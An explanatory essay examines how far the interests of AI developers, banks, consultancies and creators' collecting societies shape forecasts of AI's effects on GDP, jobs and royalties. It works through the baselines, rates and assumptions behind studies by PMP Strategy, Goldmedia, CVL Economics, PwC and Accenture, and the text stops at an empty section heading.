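# How reliable are interested parties' forecasts of AI's economic effects?

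## Who forecasts AI's economic effects, and what their figures mean

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are estimates of how AI will change output, employment, wages or the income of a particular group by some future date. Governments, investors and journalists quote them widely, usually as a single number, such as a share of jobs or a sum added to national income. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, note that published estimates of the effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecast effects on employment range from negligible to catastrophic.

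Many of the most quoted figures come from interested parties, meaning people or organizations that gain money or influence if others believe their forecasts. A commissioned forecast is one that an interested party pays someone else, usually a consultancy, to produce. An independent estimate is one whose authors and funders have no direct stake in the result.

### Who issues them, and what they stand to gain

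AI developers earn money by selling AI. Once they list on a stock exchange, their owners also gain when investors expect higher future earnings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with an $81.3 billion offering, the largest on record. Its market value at the end of the first day was $1.27 trillion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026). A valuation that high depends on investors expecting AI to become a large part of the economy, so a forecast that persuades them of this makes every shareholder's stake more valuable.

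Developers also want things from governments, including light regulation. OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025) gives the figure of A$115 billion a year by 2030 beside a ten-point plan. In the plan, OpenAI asks the country for measures including tax incentives for businesses adopting AI, new procurement rules and investment in data centres. OpenAI took the number from a 2023 report by two other interested parties: Microsoft, one of its large investors, and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. Commentators at the University of Sydney (2025) judged the supporting evidence thin and pointed to OpenAI's commercial interest in how Australia regulates AI.

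Banks collect fees when AI companies raise money. The banks that handled Anthropic's listing shared at least $550 million, of which Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley took $113 million each. Two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, published one of the best-known forecasts in 2023, three years before those fees. They forecast roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Banks keep their research staff formally apart from the staff who sell shares, so although the fees show that Goldman Sachs has a stake, they aren't evidence of how its economists reached their figure.

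Consultancies have a stake in AI's success partly because they sell AI work. Boston Consulting Group earned a quarter of its $14.4 billion revenue in 2025 from such work, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). Accenture expects its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Consultancies also write forecasts for paying clients, who may hire them again if they like the result. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI funded a report on Australia's AI opportunities whose steering committee included business groups, technology associations and several data centre providers.

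Organisations that represent creators have the opposite incentive, since large predicted losses help their case. Collecting societies license their members' music, films and writing and pass on the royalties, so stronger copyright and new licences for AI training would bring them income. CISAC, the international confederation of these societies, hired the consultancy PMP Strategy to estimate how much generative AI (software that produces text, images, music or video) would cost the makers of music and film. It published the results with a call for legislation. CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies", which assumes in advance that the value is enormous. Trade unions also benefit from predictions of heavy job losses, which help them bargain for limits on AI at work and give people a reason to join.

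Universities and public bodies have less to gain, though a striking result does bring a researcher citations, grants and invitations. Independence is a matter of degree, and some forecasters, such as the economist Anton Korinek, are hard to classify. The title slide of his Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), lists both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, with a disclaimer that the views are personal and rest on research done at the university. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other outside economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists several unresolved criticisms from reviewers. Anthropic also writes there that the model will inform the policies it proposes. The paper is a developer's publication, but it received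 more outside scrutiny than most.

### What the figures measure

Much of the confusion about jobs comes from mixing up exposure and displacement. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. To measure it, researchers usually start from a list of the tasks in each occupation, most often the US Department of Labor's O*NET database. They ask experts, workers or an AI model which tasks AI could handle, or they compare the tasks with the text of patents. They then weight each task by its importance to the job. Displacement means workers losing jobs, or creators losing income, because AI output replaces theirs.

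For exposure to lead to job losses, an employer must find the AI cheaper than the worker and reorganise the work around it. Even then, lower prices may bring in enough new customers to keep everyone employed. For these reasons the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, warns in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that exposure measures cannot be used to predict displacement. The measures also differ on whose jobs are most exposed. In one widely used index from 2013, exposure falls as wages rise (a correlation of −0.56), but in a later one, which rates progress in AI applications against the abilities each job needs, it rises with wages (0.54). When the agency estimated in 2025 that one in four jobs worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI, it added that change in the content of jobs was more likely than widespread job losses. The full headline of UN News' *AI threatens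 one in four jobs* (2025) included this point.

Suppose that a country's illustrators together earn 100 this year, and that in five years they would earn 130 without AI but will earn 110 with it. Their professional society can truthfully report a loss of about 15%, because it compares 110 with the baseline of 130. The baseline is the forecaster's assumption about what would have happened without AI. A company that sells image generators can truthfully report that illustrators' income will rise by 10%, because it compares 110 with today's 100.

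Anyone can check the 100 now and the 110 later, but the size of the loss also depends heavily on the baseline of 130, which nobody will ever observe. If the baseline were 115, the same 110 would be a loss of about 4%; if it were 150, the loss would be about 27%.

Gross and net effects differ in the same way. Suppose AI pictures take 35 of the sales that illustrators would otherwise have made, and illustrators earn 45 on jobs where they use AI tools, 30 of which they would have earned anyway. The gross effect counts all the affected activity, so one side can announce that AI takes 35 from illustrators and the other that AI supports 45 of their income. The net effect subtracts what would have happened anyway and adds up the offsetting gains and losses. Here it is 15 of new work less 35 of lost work, or minus 20, which is the difference between 130 and 110. This net effect covers only illustrators.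 A figure for the whole economy would also have to include what their customers spend elsewhere with the money they saved on pictures.

The horizon is the date or period a figure covers. If the illustrators' shortfall grows evenly, by 4 a year, it reaches 20 in the fifth year and totals 60 over the five years. Both figures are correct, but the total makes a more striking headline. CISAC gives both kinds of figure for music, €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

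Sometimes a forecast's wording leaves its horizon unclear. Particle.news' *Australia Seeks Feedback on Productivity Commission's AI Recommendations* reports an estimate from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, that AI could contribute A$116 billion to GDP over the next decade. This could be a ten-year total, which would average less than A$12 billion a year, about a tenth of OpenAI's estimate of A$115 billion a year. Or it could be the amount by which yearly GDP will be higher after ten years, which would be close to OpenAI's figure, though the two would apply to dates several years apart. The second reading seems more likely, because A$116 billion divided among some 27 million Australians is about A$4,300 each, and the same report gives A$4,300 as the gain in average wages.

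The choice of baseline also affects how large AI's effect looks in figures for the US economy. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts Korinek and colleagues' results in dollars. GDP starts at about $31.0 trillion in January 2026 and reaches $33.6 trillion by January 2030 without AI, or $34.1 trillion in the mildest of their three cases. In that case, GDP grows 10% over the four years, and AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that growth.

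### Forecasts, scenarios and "at risk" figures

A forecast in the strict sense is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with a quantity and a date, so it can turn out wrong. If someone predicts that illustrators will earn 110 in 2031 and they earn 125, the forecast was wrong.

In a scenario, by contrast, the author assumes certain conditions and calculates what would follow, without necessarily believing they will hold. Korinek and colleagues vary how many tasks AI affects, how widely businesses use it, how much it saves on each task, and how far it replaces workers rather than helping them. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios put US GDP in 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% above a no-AI baseline. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in office, sales, professional and management jobs is unemployed. They write that "the scenarios are not predictions, and we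 attach no probabilities to them". Within days, Ferreira (2026) had presented the extreme case as something close to a forecast, under the headline *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, and described an economics model that "predicts" where displaced employees may have to go.

If the gain in 2030 turns out to be 4%, none of the three scenarios will have been wrong. The model could still fail, however. If AI spread exactly as the substantial scenario assumes and GDP hardly moved, the calculation linking the two would be at fault. This test is fair but demanding, because somebody has to measure all the assumed inputs as well as the result.

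"At risk" figures are even harder to prove wrong. In the best-known example, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. They had machine-learning experts judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 632 more. *Oops* (2022), from the US technology think tank ITIF, treated the result as a prediction that 47% of jobs would likely disappear within 20 years, and compared it with what had happened to employment after nine. But Osborne and Frey had already written in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their study "wasn’t even a prediction". They said it estimated exposure and made no claim about pace. They are mostly right, although the 2013 paper did suggest "perhaps a decade or two", which readers could reasonably take as a deadline. If the 47% measures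 only exposure, employment statistics can neither confirm nor refute it.

Some publications switch between these kinds of statement within a few lines. OpenAI writes in a heading that AI "could unlock" A$115 billion a year, and in the sentence below that it "is forecast to contribute" the same amount. CISAC, summarising its music findings, writes that generative AI "could" put 24% of creators' revenues at risk in 2028 under current conditions, and in the next sentence calls this an annual loss of €4 billion. Only the statement about a loss is testable. It implies a baseline of about €17 billion and actual revenues of about €13 billion, and accountants can count the actual revenues.

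*Economic impact of AI by 2030*, by the consultancy PwC, describes its results as the potential "size of the economic prize" and warns that they may not show up in growth figures at all. Its baseline assumes that technology keeps improving at its historical average rate. PwC concedes that AI may be part of what keeps growth at that average as the gains from older technologies fade, in which case AI could contribute a great deal while GDP grew no faster than usual. This caveat is sound, but it also means that ordinary growth in 2030 would not refute the estimate.

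### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who calls a commissioned forecast unreliable may mean that it is far from independent estimates, that it is far from what happened, or that the sponsor's interest caused the gap.

A commissioned forecast can differ widely from an independent one and still be more accurate. Suppose the illustrators' society pays for a forecast that illustrators will earn 110, a university team predicts 125, and they end up earning 112. The commissioned forecast is much closer. If they had earned 126 instead, it would have been badly wrong, but the reason would still be unclear. The consultants may have bent their assumptions to please the client, the society may have picked a firm it already knew was pessimistic, or the consultants may have made an honest mistake that they would have made for any client. Economists who study stadium subsidies can compare the promised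 benefits with the results once the stadiums are built, but most AI forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived.

Forecasts also differ widely when no sponsor is involved. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, neither of which was a commissioned forecast. Both use the same formula for the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It multiplies the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, the fraction of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. Acemoglu's inputs are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which give 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and get 6.8%.

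The results differ tenfold, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. A company could publish a figure ten times Acemoglu's and still match an estimate that no interested party funded. The match would not show that the company was unbiased, since it may have searched for the highest reputable estimate it could quote.

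## The rights holders' case: creators will lose income and work

Composers, screenwriters and other creators, and the societies and unions that represent them, argue that generative AI harms creators because developers copy their work to train models, usually without asking or paying, and the models then produce music, scripts and pictures that compete with it. The heads of GEMA and Sacem, the German and French societies for composers, lyricists and music publishers, make this argument in their foreword to *AI and Music*, a study they commissioned from the media consultancy Goldmedia.

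### Why creators expect to lose

Competition from AI is strongest where customers need music but don't much care who made it. A café owner needs background music, and a television documentary producer needs two minutes of something sad. Both have usually licensed human recordings, often from a music library (a catalogue of ready-made tracks). An AI generator can produce suitable music in seconds, with no royalties to pay. The film composer Michael Beckmann told Goldmedia that people at the start of their careers were already losing such work.

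On streaming services, composers can lose income even if no listener asks for AI music. The services divide most of their revenue according to what people play, so each play of an AI track leaves less for everyone else. Many listeners let the service choose the music. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), the report behind CISAC's figures, counts 41 mood or activity playlists, such as "Intense Studying", among Spotify's 100 most-subscribed playlists. A technology company told PMP Strategy that a streaming service could raise its margins by filling its playlists with royalty-free AI tracks.

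When these studies appeared, rules on payment lagged well behind the technology. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, though rights holders dispute that this exception covers the training of generative models. Opting out is of little use to composers who can't find out whether a developer has used their songs, and most developers kept their training data secret. In the United States, the major record companies sued the AI music services Suno and Udio only in June 2024. Rights holders consider such delays harmful because training is hard to undo. Goldmedia quotes the German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, which argues that developers cannot remove what a model has learned and would have to delete the model and train a new one.

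Some of the harm might never appear in royalty statistics, because people who never become professional composers have no royalties to lose. Goldmedia's later study of Australia and New Zealand (2024) quotes the composer Lance Gurisik, who credits small early jobs with making a career possible and asks how younger composers will learn if AI takes those jobs.

The demand for payment doesn't depend on the size of the losses. Composers could argue that developers should have paid to train on their songs even if AI music took no sales. AI tracks would still compete with human ones if developers paid for every song, although licence fees would help offset the lost sales. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) quotes the conclusion of the confederation's consultants that creators will suffer "losses on two fronts". Its estimate of €22 billion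 over five years covers only the losses from competition, so missing payments for training would be additional.

### How PMP Strategy calculated the loss in music

PMP Strategy used the €11.8 billion in music royalties that CISAC's member societies collected in 2023 to represent creators' income. The consultants divided this money into streams according to how people used the music. They then projected each stream to 2028 as if generative AI had no effect, using past growth and expected market trends. This baseline grows by about 6% a year and reaches €15.8 billion. They chose a cannibalisation rate for each stream, meaning the assumed share of creators' revenue that AI output takes, and multiplied the projected revenue by that rate. The table gives their inputs in billions of euros, with the resulting loss in the last column.

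| Stream | Collected in 2023 | 2028 without AI | Cannibalisation rate | Loss in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 4.5 | 6.9 | 30% | 2.07 |
| TV and radio | 3.4 | 3.5 | 22% | 0.77 |
| Live and background | 3.1 | 4.2 | 21% | 0.88 |
| CD and video | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 0 | about 0 |

The losses add up to €3.8 billion, or 24% of the 2028 baseline. One of the study's charts gives live and background music a rate of 22%, but using that rate doesn't change either rounded figure. PMP Strategy rounds the loss up to €4 billion in its main findings, so the headline figures seem to imply a baseline nearer €17 billion.

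Even after the loss, creators would collect about €12.0 billion in 2028. That is slightly more than in 2023, though inflation would make it worth less. PMP Strategy therefore forecasts that AI will cancel out five years of growth. In its announcement, CISAC makes the different and more alarming claim that creators risk losing "a large share of their current income".

More than half of the loss comes from digital uses, so the total depends most on the 30% rate, which is an average across music streaming, video streaming, social media and video games. PMP Strategy separately estimates the loss from music streaming at €0.9 billion, about a fifth of what creators would otherwise earn there. That leaves a loss of about €1.2 billion from the other digital uses, which would bring in only about €2.2 billion without AI. The 30% average therefore implies that creators will lose roughly half of what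 they would otherwise earn from social media, video streaming and games in 2028. The consultants expect very heavy use of AI music in social media posts, but half is still a striking share, and readers have to calculate it themselves.

The 21% average for live and background music also combines two very different rates. PMP Strategy expects the music at live shows to remain mostly human, so the rate for music in shops and restaurants must be well above 21%.

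The consultants also forecast that AI tracks will take a growing share of listeners' spending on streaming. They estimate that human music earned 99% of the €36 billion market in 2023. They expect AI tracks that replace human music to take 5% of a €43 billion market in 2025 and 18% of a €57 billion market, or about €10 billion, in 2028. They expect another €1.4 billion in 2028 to be new spending on services that let people generate their own songs. The consultants thus assume that nearly nine of every ten euros spent on AI music in streaming that year would otherwise have gone to human music.

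The study's 5% figure for 2025 is its most useful number for testing the forecast early. Counting uploaded AI tracks can't confirm it, because the figure is a share of revenue and most uploaded tracks earn almost nothing. The starting point was also uncertain. PMP Strategy wrote in 2024 that the effect of AI tracks on streaming services, measured in tracks and streams, "has yet to be quantified".

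### The calculation for film and television

PMP Strategy estimates that AI will put 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk in 2028, or €4.5 billion, and €12 billion over five years. The percentage is close to the one for music, but the consultants calculated it differently. For music, they counted only complete tracks made by AI that replace human ones. For film and television, they also counted AI tools that help people do their jobs, because they expect producers to respond by cutting budgets for writing, directing and translation.

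Nearly all of the €4.5 billion that PMP Strategy expects film and television creators to lose to AI in 2028 is in payments that producers make directly, mostly fees. Collecting societies handle only a small part of these creators' income, and the forecast loss there is about €0.1 billion. To estimate the loss in direct payments, the consultants projected that worldwide production budgets would reach €229 billion in 2028 and assumed that 4–5% goes to directors and their co-authors and another 4–5% to screenwriters. They then applied cannibalisation rates of 15% for directors and 20% for screenwriters, which gave a combined loss of €3.1 billion. Raising the assumed budget shares from 4% to 5% increases this loss by a quarter.

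Translators who write subtitles and dubbed dialogue face the highest rate, 56%, on direct payments of €2.2 billion. This is probably the best supported rate in the study, because AI was already changing their work. One author told Goldmedia that many subtitling companies were using AI subtitles and having authors correct them. Among 255 dubbing and subtitling authors in France, 80% expected AI to generate subtitles automatically and 76% expected it to translate. Their answers show that AI was likely to spread in their trade, but not how far fees would fall, and a translator who corrects AI subtitles still earns something.

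### Who chose the rates

PMP Strategy says it estimated the cannibalisation rates from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, and "built and validated" its method and assumptions with the societies and CISAC's team. So the client and its members, who would benefit from a large estimate, helped choose the numbers that determine it.

Of the 54 entries in the study's list of interviews, 24 are for collecting societies. At least six more are for bodies representing record companies, music publishers, composers, film directors or other rights holders. Eight are for technology companies, including Microsoft and YouTube, but the list does not include Suno or Udio. It also has no broadcasters or advertising agencies, which buy a good deal of the music that the consultants expect AI to replace and could have said how much of it they planned to stop buying.

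The study isn't independent, because CISAC paid for it and helped set its assumptions. DAMA, a Spanish society for audiovisual authors, says it took an active part in the study's working groups. Yet DAMA calls the study the first independent report on the subject, and PMP Strategy describes its own view as "independent and objective".

The societies know in detail where royalties come from, and in 2024 there was little data on how often buyers chose AI music over human music, so it made sense to ask for their expert judgement. But a workshop can't reliably tell a rate of 30% from one of 15%, and the estimated loss is proportional to the rates. If every rate were half as high, the loss in music would be 12%, or €1.9 billion. PMP Strategy gives a single rate for each stream, with no range.

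The consultants also counted only losses. Early in the report they promise to consider creators' "revenue opportunity" as well, but they subtract nothing for composers who earn more by working faster with AI tools. They write that the study doesn't try to estimate what AI contributes to human works. Even if every rate is right, the 24% and 21% are therefore gross losses.

CISAC contrasts these losses with what AI companies will earn from music, film and video, which PMP Strategy puts at €9 billion in 2028. CISAC goes too far when it writes that this revenue comes "directly from the unlicensed reproduction of creators' works". Of the €3.7 billion from music, €2.3 billion is for software that helps professionals with tasks such as editing and mastering. PMP Strategy also describes one music service, Jen, whose developers trained it on licensed catalogues. PMP Strategy arrives at the other €1.4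 billion by assuming that four services will each have 60 million users, a tenth of whom pay €60 a year. Suno, one of the best-known services, had 12 million users in July 2024.

The words "at risk" can also disappear as the figures travel. DAMA tells its members that audiovisual creators "will suffer a 21% income loss".

### Three more studies

Goldmedia completed the first study of this kind, for GEMA and Sacem, in January 2024, ten months before PMP Strategy's report. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024) repeats that study for APRA AMCOS, the music society for Australia and New Zealand. A union and three artists' organisations paid for CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which forecasts AI's effects on jobs in the American entertainment industry.

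| Study | Sponsors | Who took part | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldmedia, Germany and France | GEMA, Sacem | 15,073 members, October–November 2023; 16 expert interviews | Up to 27% of music creators' revenue at risk in 2028 (€950 million); €2.7 billion in 2023–28 |
| Goldmedia, Australia and New Zealand | APRA AMCOS | 4,274 members, May–June 2024; 8 expert interviews | Up to 23% of music creators' revenue at risk in 2028 (A$227 million); A$519 million in 2024–28 |
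| CVL Economics, United States | Animation Guild, Concept Art Association, Human Artistry Campaign, National Cartoonists Society Foundation | 300 executives and managers, November–December 2023 | About 203,800 entertainment jobs disrupted by 2026 |

Goldmedia used much the same method as PMP Strategy. It projected royalties without AI, estimated what share of each category AI would replace, and subtracted that share. For Germany and France, it assumed royalties would keep growing at their average rate from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic slump and the recovery.

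The 27% had little to do with the 15,073 survey responses in the study for GEMA and Sacem. In explaining its method, Goldmedia says it based the rates on expert interviews, research results and the societies' revenue data. It doesn't mention the survey there, although it does on the page with the results. Most of the survey questions about income are about attitudes. In late 2023, for example, 71% of members agreed that AI might make it impossible for creators to live off their music. GEMA reports this as 71% "believing that AI will deprive them of their income", which turns a possibility for the profession into a prediction about the members themselves. Far fewer members thought that replacement was under way, with 26% agreeing that AI music was increasingly replacing human music and 38% disagreeing.

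In Australia and New Zealand half a year later, 51% agreed that AI was increasingly replacing human music. Goldmedia also asked these members directly how much of their own work AI would replace by 2028. They chose from five bands:

| Share of own work that AI will replace by 2028 | Members choosing it |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 40% |
| 21–40% | 22% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 11% |
| 81–100% | 7% |

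The average answer is about 35% if each band is counted at its midpoint. Goldmedia names this survey among the sources for its rates, but it didn't simply adopt the members' fears. Its estimate of 23% is well below what they expected and closer to the view, from an expert interview, that AI could replace 20–30% of human music within five years. The question also has weaknesses. Members who expected to lose nothing had to choose the same band as those who expected to lose a fifth of their work. It also asked about work rather than income, and a composer could lose many small jobs but keep the few that pay well.

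In both studies, Goldmedia writes that "up to" a certain share of revenue is at risk "of being impacted" by AI. It then subtracts the entire share, although revenue can be affected without disappearing. The A$227 million is the full 23% of a baseline of roughly A$990 million. The summaries at the front of both studies include "up to" in the heading but not in the text below it, and GEMA's announcement omits it altogether.

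Three studies produced similar estimates of 23%, 24% and 27%, but the studies were not fully independent. PMP Strategy interviewed GEMA's chief executive, four people at Sacem and two at APRA AMCOS, so the sponsors of both Goldmedia studies helped to inform PMP's. All three estimates also depend on expert judgement about rates that nobody had yet measured. Their agreement shows that people in and around the collecting societies held similar views in 2023 and 2024. Those views may be correct, but three separate measurements would be much stronger evidence.

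The societies immediately used the results for lobbying. In the announcement of the 27% estimate, Sacem's chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, called on the French and German governments not to oppose effective transparency requirements for AI companies in the EU's AI rules, which were then almost final.

### Whether "affected" jobs are lost jobs

CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries, who represent the employers its sponsors bargain with. It asked how their companies used generative AI and how they expected to use it over the next three years. Surveying managers is a strength, because they decide whether to adopt AI and whom to employ. But many were describing plans. According to The Decoder's *GenAI could disrupt over 200,000 entertainment industry jobs by 2026, says study*, about 72% of the companies counted as early adopters, but only 25% were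 already using generative AI. The other 47% intended to start soon.

Of the 203,800 jobs, 118,500 are in film, television and animation (21.4% of the workforce in those industries) and 52,400 are in video games (13.4%), The Decoder reports. California has the most of any state, about 62,000.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), CVL Economics counts a job as disrupted when AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of the tasks within it. The consultancy expects companies to merge some roles, replace others with new ones, and eliminate "many jobs entirely", in a passage quoted by Cartoon Brew. The figure of 203,800 affected jobs covers all these outcomes, so it is not a count of jobs lost. Suppose AI takes over a third of the drawing at a studio with ten storyboard artists. CVL Economics would count ten disrupted jobs if the studio kept all ten artists and made more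 films, and could still count ten if it dismissed three of them.

The figure therefore goes further than an exposure estimate, because it reflects what managers expected to do with AI as well as what the technology could do, but it falls well short of a forecast of redundancies. Journalists described it in different terms, some of which suggest heavier losses than others. The Decoder wrote that AI could "disrupt" jobs in its headline and "transform" them in its summary. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact Demands Urgent Attention* (2024) switches between jobs "affected" and "job disruption" within a paragraph.

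This vagueness suited the sponsors' purposes. According to NAB Amplify, they planned to use the study in their upcoming contract negotiations. A union can bargain over retraining, staffing levels or consent to the use of AI without knowing how many people will be dismissed. But the vagueness also makes the forecast hard to check. The three years that CVL Economics asked about end in December 2026. If film, television and animation companies then employ as many people as they did in 2023, the consultancy can say that the jobs have changed. If they employ 118,500 fewer, the study still did not predict that loss, and someone would have to show that AI caused it.

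## The AI industry's case: large gains, and sometimes large job losses

Composers expect AI to cost them a quarter of their royalties, but AI developers and the consultancies they hire forecast large gains from it. Some developers and banks also forecast heavy job losses. These predictions are compatible because if AI lets a company do the same work in fewer hours, the economy can produce more, but some of the company's workers may lose their jobs.

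### Why developers expect more than outsiders do

Developers can test a model before anyone else uses it. After release, they can see how often customers use it and for which tasks. Economists elsewhere have to wait for surveys and official statistics, which usually describe older models. In 2025, after academic studies had found little benefit from most companies' AI projects, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Bloomberg that such studies "never quite line up with what we see in practice" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Research commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic claims that workers are more efficient*). OpenAI does have better usage data than any university, but outsiders can't check claims based on private data.

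The industry can also argue that forecasters underestimate how fast AI will spread. Public First, a British consultancy that has worked for Google and Microsoft, once assumed that generative AI would take about 20 years to spread fully through the economy, as earlier technologies did. Its recent polling for *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) suggests a faster pace. In that polling, the share of the British workforce using AI rose from 34% to 73% in a single year, and the share using it at work every day rose from 12% to 28%.

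Some forecasters also assume that the technology will stop improving. The Australian figure of A$115 billion is based on a 2023 assumption that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It also excludes image generation. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the estimate could turn out too low.

AI is clearly spreading fast, but the weak point in this argument is that the number of users alone doesn't show how much more they produce. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, cites more useful figures in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for less than 5% of working hours, and it had raised labour productivity by less than 1%. Public First itself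 classes only 15% of British adults as advanced users.

### PwC's "size of the prize"

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, PwC published one of the most widely quoted forecasts of economic growth from AI. PwC sells advice on AI and wrote that it was using the research to help its clients get ahead of their competitors, although no outside client sponsored the forecast.

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. PwC's economists first estimated how AI affects firms' productivity, using statistical analysis and PwC's earlier research on which jobs machines could do. PwC and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, then scored products from 1 to 5 on how far AI could improve them, for example by tailoring them to each customer or saving the customer time. The economists assumed that AI adoption would follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first,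 then quickly, then slowly again.

PwC fed all this into a computable general equilibrium model, a simulation of the whole economy in which households, firms and governments respond to changes in prices and incomes, and countries trade with one another. The model let PwC include knock-on effects, such as new jobs for displaced workers, so the result is much closer to a net effect than CISAC's estimates, which count only losses.

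PwC expected world GDP to grow from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without further advances in AI. With those advances, GDP in 2030 could be up to 14% higher, a gain of $15.7 trillion. China and North America would receive nearly 70% of that gain.

About 58% of the gain in 2030 comes from consumers buying better and more personalised products. This is the least well-supported part of the forecast. To turn scores of 1 to 5 into spending, PwC had to decide how much people value better quality, and it acknowledges that it found little research on this. When it assumed that the benefit from better quality would be 35% smaller, the total fell only slightly, from $15.7 trillion to $15.2 trillion. PwC also tried two slower patterns of adoption, and the headline figure of $15.7 trillion is the highest of its four results.

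PwC warned that the figure is a potential "prize" that may never be visible in growth statistics, which makes it more like a scenario than a forecast. But the firm's press release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), states flatly that "Global GDP will be 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI". A journalist relying on the release's opening lines would have had no reason to suspect that the figure came with this warning.

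PwC also estimated that AI would "impact" 326 million jobs by 2030. By "impact", it meant that the jobs would come to depend on AI, not that they would disappear, but the figure is as easy to misread as CVL Economics' count of disrupted jobs. PwC's more recent forecast, *Value in motion*, models several futures.

### Australia's A$115 billion

OpenAI's figure for Australia comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. The consultancy Accenture prepared the research, according to SBS's *How AI tools could add $115 billion a year to Australia's economy*.

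The analysts began with the tasks that make up each occupation and set aside physical work. They then checked whether each remaining task requires dealing with people, whether it is unusual or poorly defined, and whether law, ethics or custom demands a human. They judged that AI could automate a task if none of these applied, and assist with it if one did. Both people and GPT-4 sorted the tasks. They estimated that, on average, AI could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%.

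The analysts then put a value on those hours. In their formula, a worker who hands 10% of their hours to AI and spends nine-tenths of the freed time on other tasks produces about 9% more per hour. They valued this extra work as highly as the rest of the worker's output and didn't subtract the cost of the AI. For hours in which AI assists, they added 20% of the worker's wage, because complex work pays about 20% more than work that machines can do. That pay gap is between different kinds of work, so it doesn't show that AI's help makes an hour of the same work 20% more valuable. Finally, they assumed that Australia would win about 2.3% of the world market for generative AI software, which was its share of the world's billion-dollar technology start-ups.

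The result depends most on how quickly companies adopt AI. The analysts fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in Australia, then considered which year of the internet's history was most like 2023 for AI.

| If AI in 2023 was like the internet in | Share of suitable hours in which AI is used by 2030 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 13% | A$45 billion |
| 1990 | 21% | A$75 billion |
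| 1993 | 33% | A$115 billion |

Each percentage point of adoption is therefore worth about A$3.5 billion. When the analysts checked their middle case with a different method, they got A$85 billion instead of A$75 billion. This supports the middle estimate but doesn't make the fastest case any more likely. They describe the three cases as a guide to the potential benefit, not a definitive forecast.

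The fastest case could still come true, particularly as models have improved so much. But polls of individual users can't show which path Australia is on, because the analysts were counting companies that build AI into their processes, not employees with personal ChatGPT accounts.

Those citing the forecast soon left out the slower cases. Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030* has the top figure in its title but gives all three further down. OpenAI's 2025 plan gives only the A$115 billion figure. So does Microsoft's *New research identifies Australia's most promising opportunities*, which announced a later report, though it links the figure to "fast-paced adoption".

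OpenAI asked for much more than the tax incentives and procurement rules in its ten-point list. It asked Australia to change copyright law "to accelerate AI development", roughly the opposite of what the collecting societies want, and suggested government guarantees to help finance AI infrastructure. A briefing from the Australian Treasury (2025) records that OpenAI staff met Treasury officials in June and raised data centres and the need for better planning and approvals. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, met policymakers in Canberra just before the plan came out, according to Mumbrella's *OpenAI calls on Canberra for tax breaks in AI economic blueprint*. The company had also hired as its local policy liaison Kate Pounder, who was chief executive of the Tech Council when it launched the original research.

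OpenAI later funded a report that put the gains at up to A$142 billion a year by 2030. According to Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia*, wider use of AI would contribute A$112 billion of this. Most of the rest comes from a domestic AI industry, worth A$18 billion a year, and from exports, which IT Brief Australia puts at A$11 billion. The total is almost a quarter higher than in the earlier report, mainly because the new one covered more activities. Its estimate for wider use alone is slightly below the old total.

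### Google's and Microsoft's studies of Britain and the EU

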